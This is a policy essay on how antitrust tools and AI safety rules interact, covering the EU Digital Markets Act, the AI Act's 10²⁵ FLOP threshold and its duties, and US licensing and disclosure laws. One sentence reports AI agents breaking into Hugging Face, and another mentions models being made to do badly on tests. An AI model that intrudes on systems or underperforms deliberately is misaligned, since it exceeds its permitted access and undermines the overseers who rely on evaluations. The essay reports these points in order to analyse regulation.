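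The Commission's newer tool is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that many businesses rely on to reach customers. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users switch services easily and must not rank their own products above competitors'. The Commission can impose these duties without first proving an abuse in a long antitrust case, and can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

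The EU's Digital Markets Act lists the services it covers, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Foundation models are not listed, so a model comes under the Act only as part of a listed service, for example when it writes answers in Google Search. The Act's main size test counts users, with thresholds of 45 million consumers a month and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. This test suits a social network much better than a cloud company, which may have one contract with a bank that serves millions of people.

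In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) even though they do not meet its thresholds. It planned to finish these within about a year. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing at all, was due to take about 18 months. The Data Act already requires cloud companies to let customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they may not charge for the move. But for a developer that trains on one company's chips, the technical work of moving may cost more than the fee.

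The DMA has had more direct effects on AI through phones and search. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android's features as its own Gemini. It also began to specify how Google must share search data with competitors, and whether chatbot companies qualify to receive that data. Google objected that such rules could harm users' privacy and security. The DMA partly addresses this concern by allowing gatekeepers to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of their operating systems.

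Ordinary antitrust law still applies where the Digital Markets Act does not. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case against Meta for shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp's tools for businesses, and another against Google over its use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to order access for the rivals while the case continued. Meta had argued that the chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them.

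All of these cases concern rivals' access to the market, and in none of them did the authority weigh the dangers of the models that would enter. The Commission, unusually, also supervises the largest models under the AI Act. It can therefore pass a safety problem to another of its departments, whereas the CMA has to refer it to another body. One Commission department could in principle require Google to open Android to a competitor's agent while another checked whether the provider of the agent's model had met its safety duties.

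### Separating the layers

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a few companies dominate important layers of the AI supply chain. They want to go beyond antitrust cases, which are slow and usually require proof of wrongdoing. They prefer the methods that American lawmakers once used for railways, banks and telephone networks, chiefly structural separation, duties to treat customers equally, and public provision.

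Structural separation bars a company in one layer of an industry from operating in another. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could charge rival mines more for transport. A similar rule for AI might stop a cloud company from developing models or owning a large stake in a developer. Google would have to split its cloud from Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to sell most of their shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. This would remove the conflict of interest that worried the CMA and the FTC, and nobody would have to prove material influence.

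The main economic objection to separating cloud companies from model developers is that each may add its own profit margin. Suppose a model would have 100 million customers if it were free and loses one million for every dollar on its monthly price. Computing costs $20 a month per customer. A company that owns both the cloud and the model earns the most by charging $60, which gives it 40 million customers and a monthly profit of $1.6 billion. If two companies with no close competitors split the work, the cloud company earns the most by charging the developer $60 per customer, and the developer then earns the most by charging customers $80. Customers pay $20 more, only 20 million of them buy the model, and the two companies' combined profit falls to $1.2 billion.

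If competition among cloud companies brings the price of computing to $20, the developer goes back to charging $60 and the loss disappears. The objection is therefore strongest where the cloud market is concentrated, which is also where separation seems most attractive. Integration has other benefits, such as chips designed for a single model.

Separation could also leave fewer competitors at the frontier. Google's other products help it compete, and Anthropic raised billions from two cloud companies. The US Department of Justice faced this problem in its case against Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger competitors. In March 2025 the Department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

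A cloud company with no stake in an AI developer could be a useful checkpoint for safety oversight. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify their largest customers' identities, keep records of big training runs and help regulators enforce the rules. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to overlook that developer's mistakes and be strict with its rivals. An independent company has less reason to favour any developer, although it would still lose revenue by turning a customer away.

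If separation works as intended, it brings in more developers for regulators to supervise. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance a year of releasing a model with seriously inadequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 14 percent with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and about 40 percent with ten. To get back to 14 percent with ten, regulators would have to cut each developer's risk to about 1.5 percent, with their inspectors spread over more than three times as many companies. This is a serious drawback for dangers such as biological weapons, where one badly protected model may be enough to cause the harm.

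It may not be quite as bad as it looks from the numbers. Training costs would still limit how many companies could reach the frontier, so there might be five developers there instead of ten. Supervising only two or three very rich companies is also hard, because the regulator depends on them for most of its information and expertise and can hardly shut one down when half the economy relies on it.

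### Equal access and public provision

A duty of equal treatment is less drastic because it would let cloud companies keep their models and investments, but they would have to offer computing power to every developer on the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply such duties in more than one layer, so a dominant developer might also have to sell access to its model to businesses that compete with its own applications. These duties would be difficult to enforce. Google's cloud can charge Google's own AI researchers any price because the money stays inside the company, so a regulator would have to check who gets scarce chips first as well as what they pay. Requiring identical terms could also prevent some useful discounts, such as a lower price for a developer that commits to five years.

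This proposal conflicts most directly with safety, because a safe supplier sometimes has to refuse service. A cloud company might want to turn away a developer with poor security, and a developer might want to restrict a model that is good at hacking to customers it has checked. An absolute duty to serve would forbid both. The law could allow refusals on safety grounds, but a dominant company could then refuse rivals by calling them unsafe. The best answer is probably for a public body to write the safety conditions and for suppliers to apply them to all customers, including their own subsidiaries. A cloud company could then refuse a developer for failing the published security standard, but not for competing with the company.

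Under public provision, a government would supply computing power or models itself. A public cloud could give universities and small companies an alternative to private clouds and limit what those clouds can charge. The sums that governments have considered are small compared with what frontier developers spend. In 2023 a US task force proposed a national research resource with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, which is about one-fourth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

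Public money achieves more when spent away from the frontier. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer, along with its training code and details of its data. It was well behind the best commercial models, but outside researchers can inspect how it was made, which private developers seldom allow. A public cloud could also give researchers the computing power to test companies' models. Such support carries little risk of speeding up a race, unlike the subsidies for near-frontier competitors in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

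A public developer at the frontier would not need to win customers, so it could wait three months to finish its tests without losing revenue. It might still hurry if its government wanted to stay ahead of another country. That government would also both own and supervise the developer, and ministers who had spent billions on a model would find it hard to let an inspector stop the release.

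## The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises foundation models under the AI Act and could stop a release. The Act places a few duties on every provider and much heavier ones on providers of models it classifies as having systemic risk. This classification determines which models the Office examines closely and which newcomers must do the same safety work as the market leaders.

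### How the Act classifies a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten million billion billion arithmetic operations by a computer).

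A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that companies reserve computing power long in advance, so they should know before training ends whether a model will cross it. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before customers do.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that the argument must rest on what the model can do. A start-up therefore can't rebut the presumption on the grounds that it is small or has few customers. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the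 model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The Commission designates models using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Five concern the model itself: its parameters (the numbers it learns in training), data, training computation, types of input and output, and test results. The other two concern its market: its number of registered end-users and its reach. For reach, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number.

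Under the AI Act, the size of a model's market can itself be a ground for safety duties. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, both trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, but one has 400 business customers in the EU and the other has 12,000. The Commission could designate the second model as posing systemic risk but not the first. This resembles the capital surcharge for large banks, except that the surcharge rises in several steps and the Act has only one.

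Reach alone may not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Meeting the 10,000 figure satisfies only one of seven criteria, and the legal definition also requires advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes a broad view, saying that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach. If the Commission designated a model mainly for its reach, the provider would have a reasonable argument against the designation in court.

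### Counting the computation

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or units of text, in the training data. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition for every token it reads, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so the total is six.

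| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Computation | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no |

The smaller Llama model would have crossed the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula counts only those.

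The formula covers only pre-training, but the Act counts all the computation used in training. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include later training, such as practice on automatically graded problems, and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A model that stays under the threshold in pre-training can therefore cross it later.

The guidelines also deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes all of that model on ten billion tokens uses

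6 × 405 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP,

which is more than 500 times too little to count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden, and the arithmetic bears this out. The rule does much for competition among companies that adapt models. It is less reassuring about safety, because removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes very little computing.

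### What the duties require

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider to document its model for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Informing these businesses also helps competition a little, since a business that knows a model's capabilities and limits can compare it more easily with a rival's.

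artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it the way a hostile user would. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them, and it must protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The Code of Practice details how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code's safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will find systemic risks, how dangerous a capability may become before stronger safeguards apply, and who in the company is responsible. For each model, it then runs tests, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the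 AI Office a report, normally before release. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead until safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level.

Outside evaluators usually have to test the model as well. After a serious incident, the provider must file a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted, five days if there is a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days if someone dies.

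In these respects the Code resembles the safety policies that developers wrote for themselves, but it is backed by a regulator. A company that signed the Code can rewrite its own policy when competitors pull ahead, but it must still meet its duties under Article 55.

Smaller companies get some relief. The Act requires reporting commitments in the Code to reflect differences in size and capacity, and the Code allows simpler ways of complying for small and medium-sized companies (fewer than 250 employees) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750), which must also fall within financial limits. Small signatories that can't find an outside evaluator can ask the AI Office for help. The relief covers paperwork and method, but a company of forty people with a model above the threshold must still meet every duty in Article 55, because having a small staff doesn't make its model less dangerous.

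The Act also exempts open-source models from some duties. A provider that publishes the weights (the trained parameters) and basic technical information under a free licence doesn't have to write the documentation for regulators and customers, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, where documentation matters most. It also excludes many models that people loosely call open source. On the Commission's reading, a licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for permission.

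### How negotiators weighed European entrants against safety

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for foundation models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the following June the European Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, whatever their size. In October 2023 Spain, which was chairing the talks among member states, suggested limiting the heavier duties to the most capable models, and a compromise seemed close.

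France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for models. In a joint paper that November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and wanted the law to focus on applications. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to consider. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral who also held shares in it, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

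Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that product safety law should apply to products, and that a model is closer to a programming language than to a product. The argument has some merit, since the same model may be harmless in a note-taking app and dangerous in a chemistry laboratory. But an app company cannot repair a flaw deep inside a model it rents. Moving the duties to applications would also have moved the costs to thousands of small European businesses, which would have worked against the aim of helping European entrants.

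Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk, with the threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 was above it, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Mistral's first model had seven billion parameters and would have needed about 238 trillion training tokens to reach it. That was far more than anyone used, so the threshold in effect exempted Mistral from the heavier duties in 2023.

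On 26 February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million and sell Mistral's new flagship model, Mistral Large, through its cloud. Mistral did not release the model's weights. Some members of the Parliament felt deceived, because Mistral had presented itself during the talks as the open, European alternative to American companies.

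Microsoft's investment doesn't prove that it was behind the lobbying. The €15 million would buy roughly 0.25% of Mistral at its June valuation of about €5.8 billion, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in May that the deal gave Microsoft no material influence. The episode does show how a start-up's interests change. Mistral needed light rules and a large distributor, and that distributor, Microsoft, was one of the companies Europe hoped to challenge.

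Mistral probably lost its exemption within the year. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so training it on about 13.6 trillion tokens would exceed the Act's compute threshold, and Meta was using 15 trillion at the time. A year later Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act, but Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month.

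The outcome was better than either opening position. The Parliament's version would have burdened developers of small models that pose little danger, while the French, German and Italian version would have relied on developers' voluntary commitments even for the largest models.

### What compliance costs, and for how many companies

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act predate its rules for foundation models. Researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, produced them for the European Commission in 2021. They listed each duty in the original proposal, estimated how many hours it would take, and multiplied the hours by a wage. The result was about €29,000 a year for one high-risk AI system, such as a program that screens job applicants. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to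 set one up.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used this work to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected mainly to how broadly their estimate had been applied. They said their highest figure, 17 percent on top of investment, applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps a tenth of the total, and only to companies that had none of the required practices in place.

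Neither estimate is much use for a frontier model. Thirty thousand euros a year would not pay for one safety researcher, let alone a series of tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. A rough calculation gives a better idea of which developers would find the cost significant. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours of chip time. At the same efficiency, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 8.1 million hours and cost about $16 million if chips rent for $2 an hour.

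Suppose compliance takes 15 people at $200,000 each, plus $2 million for outside testing, for a total of $5 million. That is almost a third of the cost of the training run, or 5 percent of the whole project if failed experiments and salaries bring it to $100 million. For Anthropic, $5 million would be 0.05 percent of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. Anthropic surely spends far more than $5 million on safety, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but even $200 million would be only 2 percent of that quarter's bill. The staffing figures are invented to illustrate that the burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold.

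Few companies are covered so far. The experts who drafted the Code expected its safety chapter to concern between 5 and 15 companies worldwide. There are more models than companies, because each company makes several. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extends past trends in investment and hardware and forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a moving threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would bring in about 15 new models a year.

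### The law since August 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to give businesses more time. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments did not change the compute threshold or the duties of model providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the changes were still under negotiation, noted that the delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over those providers either.

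The amendments did extend the AI Office's supervision from models to applications when both come from the same corporate group, with some exceptions. Google, for example, will mostly deal with one supervisor for Gemini and the products Google builds on it. A start-up that builds a similar product on Gemini answers to a national authority, which may interpret the Act differently. The arrangement makes sense for safety because one body oversees both the model and its applications, but it gives integrated companies a small convenience that companies building on their models lack.

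The duties for model providers took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order safeguards and impose fines. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* can give the Commission's evaluators as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the weights and source code. The evaluators can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what they tested. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

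The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

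Pressure on the Commission grew in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It also notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

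Recalling a model could reduce systemic risk but increase market concentration. By Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 percent of business spending on direct access to models. If the Commission made either company withdraw its main model, many European customers would have only one realistic alternative at the frontier, which would be close to a monopoly. As with the power to make banks drop a critical supplier, the threat is most credible against a provider whose loss would disrupt few customers.

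The AI Office is also small for the job. Enforcement was due to start with a team of 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for another 38 staff in the 2027 budget. A report that Lawfare cites recommended at least 160 people for supervising models alone by 2030. If there are 200 models above the threshold by then, 38 safety staff would have about five models each.

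A panel of 60 independent experts can warn the Office about a model, and employees of providers can report violations through a secure channel. Businesses that build on a model can also complain about its provider, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. These businesses have a commercial reason to insist on proper documentation and may notice faults before the Office does, but they have little reason to report dangers that affect neither them nor their customers.

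Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This focus would also suit small companies. But nearly all of those providers are American, and Donald Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), by October the Commission was also facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

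### Computation as a measure of danger

Critics of the threshold say that computation is a poor guide to risk, and DeepSeek's models support their case. By the formula, training its V3 model took a third of the threshold amount of computation. DeepSeek then trained V3 further in step-by-step reasoning to produce R1, which in January 2025 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A model can therefore come close to the frontier without triggering the presumption.

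The problem grows as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when negotiators agreed on the Act would take only about 4 × 10²³ three years later:

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²³.

The largest models use many times more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training, so the threshold also covers models that are no longer remarkable. It misses others that it should cover, and both errors increase with time. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), concludes that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold.

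In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of the compute threshold. They would use it as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and base decisions about safeguards on tests of what the model can do. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when a regulator can still prepare, while capability tests can only be run once a model exists. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result, since a provider might deliberately make its model do badly on a test.

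The Act mostly follows this approach. A provider can try to show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Providers have a strong incentive to contest their classification, but designating a model below the threshold, such as a future one from DeepSeek, depends on the AI Office noticing it and building a case. Because the Office has so few staff, it is likely to miss some models that should be designated.

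Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do this without a new law, but the Parliament or the member states' governments can object within three months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold.

### Whether the duties favour incumbents

The list of companies that signed the Code is weak evidence that the duties don't mainly protect established companies. If they did, one would expect those companies to welcome them and newcomers to resist. According to Soares, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but so did Mistral. Meta, which is far richer than Mistral, refused. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the expensive one. The evidence is weak because companies sign for many reasons, including good relations with a regulator.

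Much of the law's design protects market entry. Companies that follow the market leaders with smaller models avoid the heavier duties, consistent with the earlier calculations of entry costs. Almost all companies that adapt existing models avoid them too. The reach criterion puts extra scrutiny on providers that already have many customers.

Some provisions disadvantage newcomers. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance, while a company entering the market now must comply from its first day. Under the Code, signatories can also do less testing when a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model" that they know well. An established provider can use its own previous model as the reference, but a newcomer has none and will seldom know enough about a competitor's.

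The maximum fine can also take a larger share of a small company's turnover. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum for model providers as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with €50 million could in theory be fined 30 percent of its turnover, while one with €50 billion could be fined at most 3 percent, or €1.5 billion. Article 99 of the Act gives small companies the lower of two such limits, but the Commission fines model providers under Article 101, where that rule doesn't apply. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to face the maximum for a minor failing.

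The fixed threshold may harm competition more than any of these details. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well use about 10 percent less compute to avoid the duties. The resulting model would be slightly worse and hardly any safer. In 2023 only the leading companies had to consider this. As chips get cheaper, more second-tier companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP every year without getting closer to the frontier, and $5 million matters more to them than to the leaders.

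Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would relieve many developers of these duties. It would also free models like Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would have to identify the dangerous models between the two thresholds itself. That is a reasonable trade-off if the AI Office has the staff to test models below the new threshold. Without that staff, the higher threshold would help competition mainly by weakening supervision.

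## Licensing proposals and size thresholds in United States law

American legislators have mostly set the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Several of their laws and bills apply the heaviest duties only to companies that also exceed a revenue or spending threshold. The proposals that opened the debate in 2023 were stricter and would have required developers to get the government's permission to operate.

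### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included the economist Anton Korinek and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

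Anderljung and colleagues argued that punishing developers after harm occurs would not work well for frontier models. A model can have a dangerous ability that its developer did not expect, safeguards can fail after release, and theft or copying can spread the ability to people nobody supervises. They proposed safety standards, a register of developers and an authority to enforce the standards. The authority might inspect developers and fine them, or it might require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to train one. They acknowledged that such rules could hurt competition and lead to regulatory capture.

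Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for AI legislation in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework set no size threshold. Licensed companies would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents.

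### What a licence prevents and whom it keeps out

A licence moves the safety check to before release, when nobody has downloaded the model or been hurt by it. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one is seriously dangerous. The testers catch a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, but they wrongly fail 10 percent of the safe ones. On average they block 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so most of the models they block are safe.

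The licence can still be worth its cost. If releasing the dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, and wrongly holding back a safe one costs $200 million, the licence prevents $8 billion of harm a year at a cost of $380 million. If the dangerous model would cause only $300 million of harm, the licence prevents $240 million a year, which is less than it costs. Licensing therefore makes most sense for models that could do enormous damage.

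A newcomer would probably find the fee easier to bear than the wait. A start-up that spends $100 million a month and has $600 million left would run out of money by the end of a six-month review, before it had sold anything, while an incumbent could keep selling its previous model. The start-up's product would also lose value during the review. Roodman found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which amounts to 72 percent over six months.

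Evidence from occupational licensing is consistent with the idea that keeping competitors out raises prices more than certifying quality does. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers who didn't. Government certification, which recognises a worker's skills without barring anyone else from the job, had a much smaller effect on pay. However, licensed workers may differ from others in ways the economists could not measure.

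### SB 1047 and the veto

California came close to enacting a strict law in 2024. SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of more than $100 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill did not require a licence. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. It had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer would judge the risk itself, and the state's attorney general could sue. Fines for the most serious violations could reach 10 percent of the cost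 of the training computation, or 30 percent for repeat offences.

The bill's cost test would have loosened over time. At the efficiency Meta reported for Llama 3.1, training a model on 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 81 million hours of chip time, or about $160 million at $2 an hour. Below about $1.23 an hour, the same training run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. This protects new companies, which can use more computing power each year without being covered, but the same model is just as dangerous when it costs less to train.

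Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He worried that it would slow innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

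These objections conflict. A law that covered small but dangerous models would apply to many more start-ups, and possible harm to start-ups was one of the main arguments against SB 1047. Newsom's point about use is sound for a model that screens job applicants but weaker for one that could help build a weapon, because the person misusing it will not identify themselves as a high-risk customer.

### Disclosure in California and New York

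After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but drops the cost test. Any company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

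The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. It must also summarise its risk assessments with each release and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

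SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model's release, and it doesn't require a developer's safety framework to be effective. A large developer with weak safety standards can comply by publishing them and following them. The law relies on customers, journalists and researchers to notice weak standards, and on whistleblowers to report when a company breaks its own rules.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law requires none. Late changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes, based on the $81 billion of annualised revenue that Parekh reported. The fines apply only to large developers,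 so smaller frontier developers don't face them if they ignore their lighter duties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on release and adopted California's thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

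As amended, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It is somewhat stricter than SB 53 because it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums.

Both states therefore moved from deciding which models were acceptable to requiring developers to explain their practices. This made the laws much less burdensome for newcomers, but gave up the main advantage of a licence, that someone other than the developer can refuse approval.

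### Proposals for a federal power to block models

In June 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, revived the idea of blocking releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. An outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

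Amodei said that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws until then, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because rules written before anyone understood the risks could easily have targeted the wrong ones. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had proved the danger was real. He also wanted safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such safeguards matter for competition because an official who can block one company's model can greatly help its rivals.

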